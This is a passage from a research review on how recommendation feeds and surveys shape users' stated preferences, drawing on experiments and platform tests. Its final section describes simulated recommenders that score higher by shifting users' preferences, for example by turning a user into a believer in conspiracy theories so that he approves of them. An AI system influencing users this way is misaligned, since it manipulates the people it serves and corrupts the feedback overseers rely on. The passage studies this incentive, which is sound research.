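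Exposure may still contribute. The two groups repeated 83% and 88% of their choices when they had received the face they really chose. Swapping a face therefore lowered consistency by about 22 points, and extra exposure to the rejected face lowered it by 10. Each percentage is based on only 60 choices, so the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

All of this happened within a single session, and evidence on longer periods is mixed. In an experiment by Taya and colleagues, false feedback about choices between faces changed people's preferences in the short term but not a week later. Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names were supposedly flashing on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, but people raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen, and some of the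 change remained up to three years later.

### Political answers a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to surveys. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people at a Swedish university, participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, including one that proposed free homework help for all elementary school pupils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to disagree.

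Half the participants, chosen at random, only had to read out the statement and say their answer. The others also had to explain their reasons. Participants could correct an answer at any time, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

The table shows how far their answers had moved from the original position towards the false one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures come from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

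| What people did with the altered answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Accepted it without explaining | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected it, in the group asked to explain | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected it, in the other group | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A week later, between 41% and 47% of the altered answers that people had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original position. For unaltered answers, the figure was between 12% and 17%. Nobody had given participants arguments for the false position, and the experimenter had only asked why they held it.

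These figures overstate the average effect of altering an answer, because people tended to correct the answers they felt surest about. The fairest comparison includes all altered answers, corrected or not. A week later, these had moved about 5 points further than unaltered answers in the first experiment and 7 points further in the second.

The effect of explaining is also less certain than the table suggests. Strandberg and colleagues randomly chose who had to explain, but their main comparison covers only the altered answers that people accepted. People who had to explain corrected somewhat more of the altered answers (53% compared with 44% in the first experiment, and 56% compared with 46% in the second), so the ones they accepted may have been on issues they cared less about. When the researchers counted all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the movement a few minutes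 later, and this increase was not reliable in either experiment.

Explaining an answer falsely attributed to them may help some people notice that it isn't theirs, but lead others to argue for it. The extra corrections that came with explaining were not statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for how strongly and confidently people held their views. The researchers did see people start to argue for the false position before realising the mistake. Among answers that people eventually corrected, those they had talked about for longer moved further towards the false position, but talking time made no reliable difference for answers they accepted.

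Strandberg and colleagues think that people partly work out their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as they work out other people's. A person who believes she agreed with a policy infers that she supports it, and hearing herself argue for it gives her more evidence. The researchers don't consider this irrational, because people's past answers are usually good evidence of what they think.

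As with film ratings, participants may have repeated a remembered answer without changing their opinion. The researchers measured only ratings, and they stopped after a week. A better test would ask people months later to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a politician about the proposal.

Involvement in politics did not reliably help people catch the altered answers. People with stronger and more confident opinions caught more of them, as did people who scored higher on a short test of the ability to override a wrong first answer. Most users probably hold their opinions about video genres less firmly than their political views. If a service wrongly told a user that she liked celebrity news, and asked her to confirm it and say why, she might well accept the label and come to believe it. No experiment described here tested this, but the procedure would be very similar to the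 one used with the altered answers.

### Discussion with people who saw something else

People who discuss a preference in a group hear reasons that might not have occurred to them alone. This could correct a one-sided explanation, depending on who is in the group. Strandberg and colleagues describe research by Kogan and Wallach in which groups that reached a joint position tended to be more extreme than their members' average beforehand. Groups that discussed an issue changed more than groups that only listened to a recording of another group's discussion, so taking part seems to have an effect of its own.

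In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson tested whether the makeup of a discussion group changes framing effects. A framing effect occurs when people's opinion of an issue depends on which aspect of it a description emphasises. Participants read an article about a proposal to reform campaign finance, in a version that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect survived in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups where some members had read one version and some the other.

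Since discussion alone did not remove the effect, the benefit seems to have come from hearing the other frame. Druckman and Nelson also found that framing effects tended to be short-lived, so a mixed discussion may partly have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

In a group discussion, users with different feeds can tell each other what they have missed. One may have seen mostly complaints about a new policy, for example, and another mostly praise. But if a platform shows everyone the same kind of content and hides the same alternatives, the group has no such knowledge to share. Before Chen and Yang's experiment, a discussion among Beijing students who had read only Chinese news might have left their low demand for foreign reporting unchanged.

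Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs much larger discussions, called Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing materials, discuss proposals in small online groups, put questions to experts, and answer a survey before and after. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots.

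By the end of the second forum, most participants accepted that chatbots could use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. That condition is useful to a company, and a simple approval rating would not include it. Participants may already have believed it but never had the chance to say so.

When opinions change between the two surveys, it is hard to say why. By the second survey, participants have received information, met people who disagree with them, thought about the issue for longer, and learned that a company wants their opinion. Comparing them with people who answer both surveys without taking part can rule out the effect of outside events. To separate the other causes, organisers would also need one group that only reads the briefing materials and another that discusses the issue without reading them.

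### How briefings and moderators can steer

Briefing materials determine which options people compare. Suppose a forum on celebrity clips asks participants whether to show fewer clips or the same number. Many may choose fewer. If the materials also mention letting users set a daily limit, some of those people may prefer that and leave the ranking unchanged. Both versions of the materials could be accurate, but participants who read the shorter one couldn't know what it left out.

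How discussion materials present the options may also matter. Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* describes research on the hypothesis that people have more civil and productive conversations when the materials present a range of approaches rather than a two-sided debate. The hypothesis is about the quality of conversation. But if the presentation affects how people talk, it could also affect what they conclude, since a two-sided debate leaves less room for a third answer.

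Moderators can steer a group by choosing what its members think about. Strandberg and colleagues compare their results with a study by Broockman and Kalla, who used ten-minute doorstep conversations to encourage people to take another person's perspective. The conversations shifted attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100. They were meant to change people's minds, whereas a forum moderator is supposed to be neutral. But a moderator could unintentionally have a similar effect by asking a group to imagine being the target of an abusive post and never to imagine having a platform remove their own post by mistake.

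Asking someone to argue for a proposal can also change that person's own view. In an experiment by Janis and King, people who argued aloud for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved towards it more than people who did not, even though they knew they were playing a role. A moderator may have more influence if she summarises a participant's view slightly wrongly ("so you think the platform should remove these posts") and then asks for reasons, because the participant may take the summary as their own position. The choice blindness experiments make this plausible, although they did not involve moderators.

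Organisers could test for steering by randomly assigning each group one of two sets of materials. People who disagree about the issue would write the two sets, and both sides would check them for accuracy. Organisers could also rotate moderators between groups. If the groups' conclusions vary with the materials or moderator, some of what looks like considered judgment comes from the organisers. Similar conclusions would be reassuring, but the test could not reveal an option that both sets of materials left out.

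### When reflection corrects and when it adds

Reflection is most likely to correct an earlier influence when it adds something the influence left out. For example, someone who has read only one frame can learn about the other from a person who read it. Reflection can also expose an inconsistency. A user who asks for fewer celebrity clips and more music interviews may find that the requests conflict because many of the clips are interviews with musicians. She can then say which request matters more to her. In both cases, people can give a reason for changing their answer that they could have checked beforehand.

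Explaining a preference without new information is less reliable. It may help with a quick emotional reaction, as the headline experiments suggest, because people can decide to set the feeling aside. It is less likely to remove a liking that comes from repeated exposure, because people often don't know that exposure is the cause. A user who likes a presenter mainly because she has seen him a hundred times will probably say that he is funny or well informed. Her explanation leaves the effect of exposure in place and may add a new bias towards whatever is easy to put into words.

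Asking people to justify an answer they did not give is the riskiest method, since even a brief defence can change their later answers. A service should let users state their preferences before it shows them any guess about what they like, and keep that first answer alongside the explained one. It could then ask a random half of users for reasons, and ask everyone about the same items again a few weeks later. If the two groups differ at first and then converge, the explanations changed the answers only temporarily. If the difference lasts, the service still has to find out whether the users who gave reasons learned something or persuaded themselves, for example by checking whether they can name facts about the content that the others don't know.

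## Feeds built from surveys and interviews

Large platforms usually survey users by showing a short question next to a post, collecting answers from a few people, and using a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered. They rarely ask users to explain what they want, but some researchers have built whole feeds from interviews. Both methods have raised users' ratings in short tests, though which posts rank highest depends heavily on the question asked.

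### From an answer to a ranking score

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook's short-video feed uses surveys. Every day, the company asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. It weights the thousands of answers to correct for people who don't respond, converts each to a yes or no, and trains a small model to predict the result.

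That model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of how a user will behave, so it can estimate an answer for someone who has never seen the survey from the answers of people with similar predicted behaviour. But the estimate therefore still depends partly on engagement. If a user tires of celebrity clips but keeps watching them out of habit, the model may still predict that they match her interests.

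The predicted answer then becomes one more term in the ranking score, which gives videos with high predictions a modest boost and moves those with low predictions down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, when the system selects which videos to consider.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give an exact formula for a similar survey that Meta ran on a video feed. The survey asks users how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. A model estimates the probability *p* that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely", and the system adjusts the video's score:

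- if *p* is above 0.76, new score = old score + *α*
- if *p* is below 0.38, new score = old score − *β* × (0.38 − *p*)
- otherwise, the score stays the same

Suppose *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.5. A video with a score of 1.00 and a *p* of 0.20 drops to 0.91, while one with a score of 0.95 and a *p* of 0.80 rises to 1.00 and overtakes it. The researchers chose the cutoffs so that about 80% of the boosts and 60% of the demotions would be correct, which means roughly four in ten demotions affect videos the user would not have rated negatively.

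Answers are scarce because surveys interrupt people. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears on about 0.5% of views, and users click on it less than 2% of the time. That is fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. To keep clicks and viewing times from outweighing these answers, the researchers used a separate part of the model to learn from them. It learns to score videos with satisfied answers above those with dissatisfied ones.

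Kuaishou's model also updates continuously as new answers arrive. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because users' interests change. However, if the feed itself has changed users' answers, the model will learn from those changes too.

The timing of a survey affects which videos it covers. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so it learns little about videos that people skip immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random, including after skipped videos.

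### Results of the live tests

Before the survey model, Meta used rules of thumb to guess which videos matched a user's interests. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by the rules and 63.2% of those identified by the survey model. The survey model also found 66.1% of the videos that users considered a match, compared with 45.4% with the rules.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These results suggest that ranking by survey answers doesn't have to reduce engagement.

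The shaping problem makes the higher ratings harder to interpret, because even a small effect of exposure would be enough to account for the increase. If 40% of ratings were high to begin with, a 5.4% increase would bring that to about 42%, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.06 if the underlying opinions follow a bell-shaped distribution. For starting shares between 20% and 60%, *d* would be between 0.04 and 0.09. Repetition shifted moral judgments of headlines by about as much in the two experiments from Brady and Effron's supplement. This doesn't show that exposure caused the increase, because those experiments measured something different and both groups of Reels users saw plenty of videos.

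Bakhshi and colleagues tested their ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Likes rose by 0.17%, reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. All the published outcomes concern behaviour or content quality, so they don't show whether users gave better survey answers at the end of the two weeks.

Kuaishou's test lasted seven days and covered two parts of its service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one and 0.53% in the other, while viewing time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%. Satisfaction and engagement may have risen together because they are closely related on this platform. Li and colleagues found that users engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. The researchers take this as evidence that the survey works, but answers that closely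 follow engagement are less able to correct it.

Users may also be satisfied with each video and still watch too many, as with the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. None of these tests reports whether users regretted the extra viewing.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Outside researchers usually can't change a platform's ranking, but they can ask users about its results. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw both sets in a mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

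Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological set (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). After reading its political tweets, users felt worse about the other side.

Because the chronological tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, those choices can't explain the difference. But Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm also affects the chronological feed.

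The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness, than the engagement-based one.

The simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed users less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. It also did not significantly change how users felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based feed. Building feeds from what people say they want may therefore reduce the attacks they see on their own group without making their feeds any fairer to others.

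The small pool of tweets may have contributed to this result. The algorithm had chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for users to accept. Users also had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied, and the researchers ordered these at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed more content from the user's own side. That ordering reflected the researchers' own preference for civility, since users had rated the tied tweets equally.

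Milli and colleagues contrast their results with a Facebook study by Agan and others, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't necessarily reduce it.

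More recent research on X (formerly Twitter) measured people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users how important values such as tradition, caring and personal achievement were to them. A language model then rated how strongly posts expressed these values. Users' values correlated 0.30 on average with those common in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

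Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but this was much less true of replies, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that it may therefore count arguments as interest and show people more to argue about. They haven't tested this directly, and only 149 participants provided usable data on their own engagement. If they are right, X could bring its feed closer to users' values without surveying them, by changing the weights on behaviour it already records.

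### Ten coins and an ideal feed

Kim and colleagues had participants aged 18 to 24 spend one minute browsing a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and reacting to them by instinct. Participants then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The limited number of coins made them choose between posts, whereas a user who rates posts one at a time can ask for more of everything.

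Participants engaged with low-quality sources about as much as with high-quality ones, but gave high-quality sources significantly more coins. The researchers counted someone as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category at most one coin. Only four participants showed no such gap. Still, one minute of instinctive browsing in a mock feed is a rough measure of what people usually click on.

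Like choices between clips, coins have an advantage over ratings for studying the effects of exposure, because a user can't give more coins to everything when her standards change. But they can't show whether she would prefer a shorter feed, because she has to spend them all.

In follow-up interviews, 20 participants designed a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They discussed what values should guide the feed, then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15. The participants' feeds differed from an engagement ranking more than randomly ordered feeds did. These feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, but they were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking.

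This seems to contradict the Twitter study, in which stated preferences reduced the number of posts from the other side. This may be because the two studies asked different questions. Someone may think a good feed should include opposing views, especially when designing it for another person, and still say they don't want to see a particular tweet from an opponent. But the studies also differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues deliberately included posts from across the political spectrum, and 30% of their 20 interviewees were independents. Asking the same people both questions about the same posts would show how much the wording matters.

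### Feeds built from an interview

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people get a better feed if an AI interviewer helps them describe it. Each of 400 participants first wrote a short description of a feed they would like, such as one about sports or local news. The researchers then randomly assigned them to describe it again, either by answering an AI interviewer's questions or by filling in a form with prompts about the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid.

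The interviewer asked first about purpose, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. After each answer, participants said how important that preference was. When one participant wanted news about "my community", the interviewer asked which region they meant. The person answered northeast Ohio, and later praised the new feed's local focus.

A language model used each description to select and rank posts from a pool of up to 20,000 on the social network Bluesky. Participants saw their old and new feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

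| How people wrote the second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview produced a reliable preference for the new feed, but the form did not. People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in their new feed, up from 50% in their first, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. Many people who used the form hardly changed their description, and some couldn't tell their two feeds apart. People seem to have needed specific questions and examples rather than just a list of things to consider.

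More detail sometimes made a feed worse. Some participants found the interview-based feed repetitive and preferred the variety of the first one. Others had asked for so many qualities that few posts met them all. One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the short description than from the long one. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

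The interview also seems to have changed how people rated posts. Both groups wrote their first description in the same way, before the researchers divided them, so their first feeds should have been about equally good. Yet the odds of giving a post in the first feed a higher rating were 1.36 times as high for people who had used the form as for people who had been interviewed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more demanding by having them think about what they really wanted. Another possible explanation is that the first feed looked worse to the interviewed group because they rated it alongside a better one.

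A platform that compares average ratings could miss the improvement that interviews make to people's feeds. Among interviewed people, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as great for posts in the new feed as for posts in the first one. But interviewed people had also rated their first feeds lower than the other group did, and that difference was slightly larger, at 1.36 times the odds. A platform that compared interviewed users on their new feeds with other users on basic feeds would therefore find the interviewed users slightly less satisfied. To detect the improvement, it would have to show the same people both feeds, as the researchers did.

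Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that such suggestions help form preferences as well as express them. As in the poster experiment, people may have settled on whatever was easiest to put into words, but here the AI supplied many of the words. If an interviewer regularly offered "practical tips" as an example, many users might end up with feeds full of practical tips. The researchers recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users revise their answers.

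### How the question changes the ranking

Khambatta and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that wording matters, because they built two recommenders from two versions of the same question. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained one model on each set of answers and used the models to recommend a single article to each new participant. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. The figures below the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

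| Measure | "Actually" model | "Ideally" model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "ideally" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actually" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. A platform that asked people whether they had enjoyed the article would choose the "actually" model, while one that asked whether their time was well spent would choose the "ideally" model. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the difference can't be due to who chose to read.

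Both models learned from survey answers, so the 12-percentage-point gap in the first row is between two kinds of stated preference. A platform that replaces clicks with surveys still has to choose which kind to use.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions that platforms might ask users: whether a video matches their interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they are likely to return for more like it. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. Answers about returning correlated 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests.

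These correlations varied with the type of content. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, the wish to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). People apparently return to some videos because they find them useful and to others because they like the subject.

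The choice of question can therefore change which video ranks higher. Suppose a user gives a celebrity clip 4 out of 5 for matching her interests and 2 for being worth her time, and gives a repair tutorial 3 and 4. Ranking by interests would put the clip first, but ranking by whether a video was worth her time would put the tutorial first. The correlations don't show how often this happens or which kinds of content would gain. To find out, researchers would have to rank the same videos for the same people by each question.

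Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the question about returning. Adding its answers to a model that predicted whether users would come back the next day raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to the other two questions made no reliable difference. But people can expect to return to something they would rather use less. In the phone experiment, participants predicted their own use fairly accurately while wishing they used their phones less. A user who answers "very likely" because she knows she can't resist celebrity clips would get more of them.

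When a survey asks people whether they want to see more posts like this, their answer is closer to a request than a prediction. But "like this" is vague. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a person who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys and may be interested in the awards, the artist or the dress. A request for more posts like that one is also ambiguous, because the model has to infer which feature the user meant.

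Platforms also put this wording on buttons. According to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023), choosing "Show More" or "Show Less" temporarily raises or lowers the ranking of that video and others like it. Because anyone can press the button, a few active users can account for most of the responses, and people can use it to manipulate the ranking. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues consider random sampling an advantage of surveys, although it doesn't help much if hardly anyone answers.

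### What happens after several weeks

None of these studies reports asking the same users the same question before they switched to a new feed and again after several weeks on it. Khambatta and colleagues recommended one article in a single session, and Popowski and colleagues' study also took one session. Milli and colleagues let people take part up to four times over about two weeks, but nobody used the simulated feed or the feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants designed. The test of Kuaishou's ranking lasted one week, and the test of Bakhshi and colleagues' ranking lasted two. Meta's account of the Reels test compares groups of users but does not give the test's length or track how individual users' answers changed.

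Short tests like these are normal. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, although some teams compare users with and without new features for six to 12 months. Results can reverse over time. When Facebook removed some of its measures against low-quality content for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising.

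Those examples concern behaviour, but survey answers could also change in either direction. Users may get used to a better feed and stop rating it so highly, much as ratings of warm chatbots fell over a month. Or they may come to like whatever the feed shows them more often, and then ratings would keep rising even if the selection stopped improving. An increase after one or two weeks is compatible with both. An interview-based feed could also become outdated, and Popowski and colleagues suspect that very specific preferences may be less stable than general ones.

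A survey-based feed might also keep low demand from growing, as censorship seems to have done among the Beijing students. A Twitter user who says she doesn't want to see several hostile tweets from the other side may then see fewer tweets of any kind from that side, including civil ones she might have liked. Nobody has followed users for long enough to know whether this happens.

A platform could test whether a survey-based feed changes how users rate posts by setting aside a varied collection of posts that no feed will show. It would randomly assign users to the old ranking or the survey-based one, and have everyone rate some of the reserved posts at the start and others of the same kinds two months later. If the two groups rated the later posts alike, higher ratings for the survey-based feed would probably mean that it chose better posts. If users of the survey-based feed rated the kinds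 of posts it had favoured higher than the other group did, the feed would have changed the answers that the platform uses to judge it.

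## Does a considered answer escape the influence of the feed, or follow it later?

The live tests of survey-based feeds that reported their length ran for a week or two, which is too short to show where people's answers end up. In mathematical models of changing preferences, a considered answer can seem independent of the feed for weeks and still follow it eventually, so a longer test should look for this delayed change.

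### Models in which taste follows the feed

Curmei and colleagues treat a rating as the match between a user's taste and an item, calculated in the same way as in the model by Carroll and colleagues but with some random noise. Each exposure then moves the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item:

new taste = old taste + *γ* × (item − old taste)

In several of their simulations, *γ* is 0.1. If the recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, it keeps recommending the same item, and the user's taste converges on that item. If it picks at random, her taste wanders around the middle.

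Curmei and colleagues also model habituation, in which taste drifts back towards a fixed baseline whatever the feed shows, so someone who started out indifferent to sport gradually becomes indifferent again. They then combine this drift, at a rate of 0.01, with the effect of exposure, at a rate of 0.1. At those rates, a user's taste would settle about 91% of the way from her baseline to an item she sees constantly, because 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) is 0.91.

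In the conditioning variant, the user's expectation for each item is an average of her past ratings. Her taste moves towards an item if it is better than she expected and away from it if it is worse. In simulations, this produces cycles. A run of good items raises her expectations until an ordinary one disappoints her, and she loses interest until something new appeals to her. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature and say the cycles may point to a weakness in the model.

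All of these rules are assumptions based on laboratory findings, not estimates from a real feed. Curmei and colleagues did not test them on data from a recommender and don't claim the rules would fit it well. The rules also treat scrolling past a clip the same as watching it.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), researchers at the music service Deezer, criticise the exposure rule in *Ex2Vec*. They point out that moving a listener's whole taste towards the Rolling Stones can move it away from the Beatles, although people can like both. The rule also leaves out the inverted U, in which liking rises with exposure and then falls. In their model, each play brings the listener closer only to that song, and the effect fades with time.

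One set of listening records covers songs released in August 2022. On first hearing, people played about 62% of songs nearly to the end. Among listeners who went on to play a song at least 17 times, that share rose and then fell with repeated plays. Among those who played it between 5 and 16 times, it only fell. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) had already reported a rise and fall in interest for new songs. But listeners decided how often to play each song, so we can't tell from these records whether repetition caused the rise. The records also show only what people played, not what they would have said they wanted.

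### Delay, partial resistance and escape

None of these models separates a person's taste from her considered judgment. The following illustration adds that judgment as a second layer. It is not from Curmei and colleagues, and its numbers are invented.

A user starts with a taste of 0 for celebrity clips, the clips sit at 1, and her feed shows her one a day. Each exposure closes 10% of the gap between her taste and the clips. Her considered judgment, meaning how much she says on reflection that she wants such clips, closes 2% of its gap to her taste:

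new taste = taste + 0.10 × (1 − taste)

new judgment = judgment + 0.02 × (taste − judgment)

Both lines use the values from before the exposure, so after the first clip her taste is 0.10 and her judgment is still 0. After the second, her taste is 0.19 and her judgment is 0.002.

The table adds two other versions. In one, her judgment follows her taste but also moves 2% of the way back to its starting point each time. In the other, her judgment ignores her taste.

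| Exposures | Taste | Judgment follows taste | Judgment follows but is pulled back | Judgment ignores taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Whether a considered judgment escapes the feed's influence depends on how closely it follows taste. If the judgment simply follows taste, reflection only delays the influence. If something also pulls the judgment back, reflection reduces the influence but doesn't remove it. If the judgment doesn't depend on taste at all, it escapes the influence.

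Depending on the preference, a considered answer might follow the feed later, partly resist it, or escape its influence. It would make sense for the answer to follow later if people work out what they want partly from what they notice themselves enjoying, much as Strandberg and colleagues think people infer their political attitudes from what they have said and done. The answer could partly resist the feed if something else in a person's life, such as a job that starts early, keeps reminding her of her earlier view. It is most likely to escape when the preference rests on something the feed can't change, as when a user wants subtitles because he is deaf.

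With partial resistance, the final level depends on the relative strength of the two pulls. They are equal in the table, so judgment settles halfway. If the pull back were only a quarter as strong as the pull towards taste, judgment would settle at 0.8. Even a weak pull back stops judgment from following taste all the way, but it may not reduce the shift much.

After ten exposures, the three judgments are 0.07, 0.06 and 0, which would be hard to tell apart in an ordinary survey. So if a considered answer has barely moved after ten days, that is only weak evidence that it is independent of the feed. The headline experiment in which deliberation roughly halved the effect of repetition also can't show whether a considered answer escapes the feed's influence or follows it later, because people gave their judgments only once, soon after the exposure.

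### Why training on later answers can reward influence

If people's judgment follows their taste with a delay, waiting longer to survey them gives the feed more time to change them before they answer. A platform that surveys users after several weeks and trains its ranking on their answers may therefore not escape the feed's influence.

Suppose a varied feed picks better clips, which raises users' considered ratings by 0.2 from the first day. A narrow feed picks clips no better than before but shows one celebrity repeatedly, and considered ratings rise as in the delay version of the illustration. A platform that compares the two feeds after ten exposures would choose the varied one. The narrow feed moves ahead after 21 exposures, and after 50 its gain is 0.55, compared with 0.2 for the varied feed. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raised the score.

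Carroll and colleagues describe the same incentive for systems that maximise engagement over a long period. Some preferences are easier to satisfy, either because the platform has more content to match them or because strong preferences lead to more engagement than mild ones. A system can therefore gain by moving users towards those preferences. The argument also applies to survey answers, because it depends only on the score coming from people the system has already influenced.

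One simulation study evaluated each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Simulated recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
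| Plans ahead, with all three values in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead did best on the first measure, the only one a platform would normally see, but scored slightly below zero on the other two. Including all three measures in its objective reduced its first score by about 30% but greatly improved the others.

The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would benefit the recommender. It therefore shows that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on real platforms. A real platform would also have to estimate people's preferences from their behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues did this for systems trained on simulated users, the estimates still ranked the better recommender higher, but they overstated how well the worse one did. Its three scores added up to an estimated 7.17, when the actual total was 3.36.

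*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows why scoring a system by users' final judgment can strengthen its incentive to influence them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would value the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who values each one at 100. If the score adds up his ratings as he gives them, it is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three, so the system gains from influencing him only if it shows him at least three. If the score is his final verdict on everything he saw, a single exposure is enough to score 100, because he now approves of it. Asking him again later would not reveal a problem, since he would say he wants more.

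The paper defines influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. By this definition, influence can also keep an answer the same. A user who gives celebrity clips a 4 in both January and June might have tired of them by April if the feed had not kept her interested. Comparing her answers over time can't detect this. The platform also needs to know how similar people with a different feed answered.

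Other common measures can miss the problem too. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that kept pushing users' tastes in the direction they were already moving. It achieved higher ratings and more varied viewing than a standard method that is optimal when tastes are fixed, because it kept changing what people liked. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) model an algorithm designed for fixed preferences, even though its recommendations draw users towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns users' preferences correctly after helping to form them, so accurate predictions don't rule out influence. Versions that experiment little and mostly repeat what has worked so far can polarise users' preferences.

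### Learning a preference that was already there

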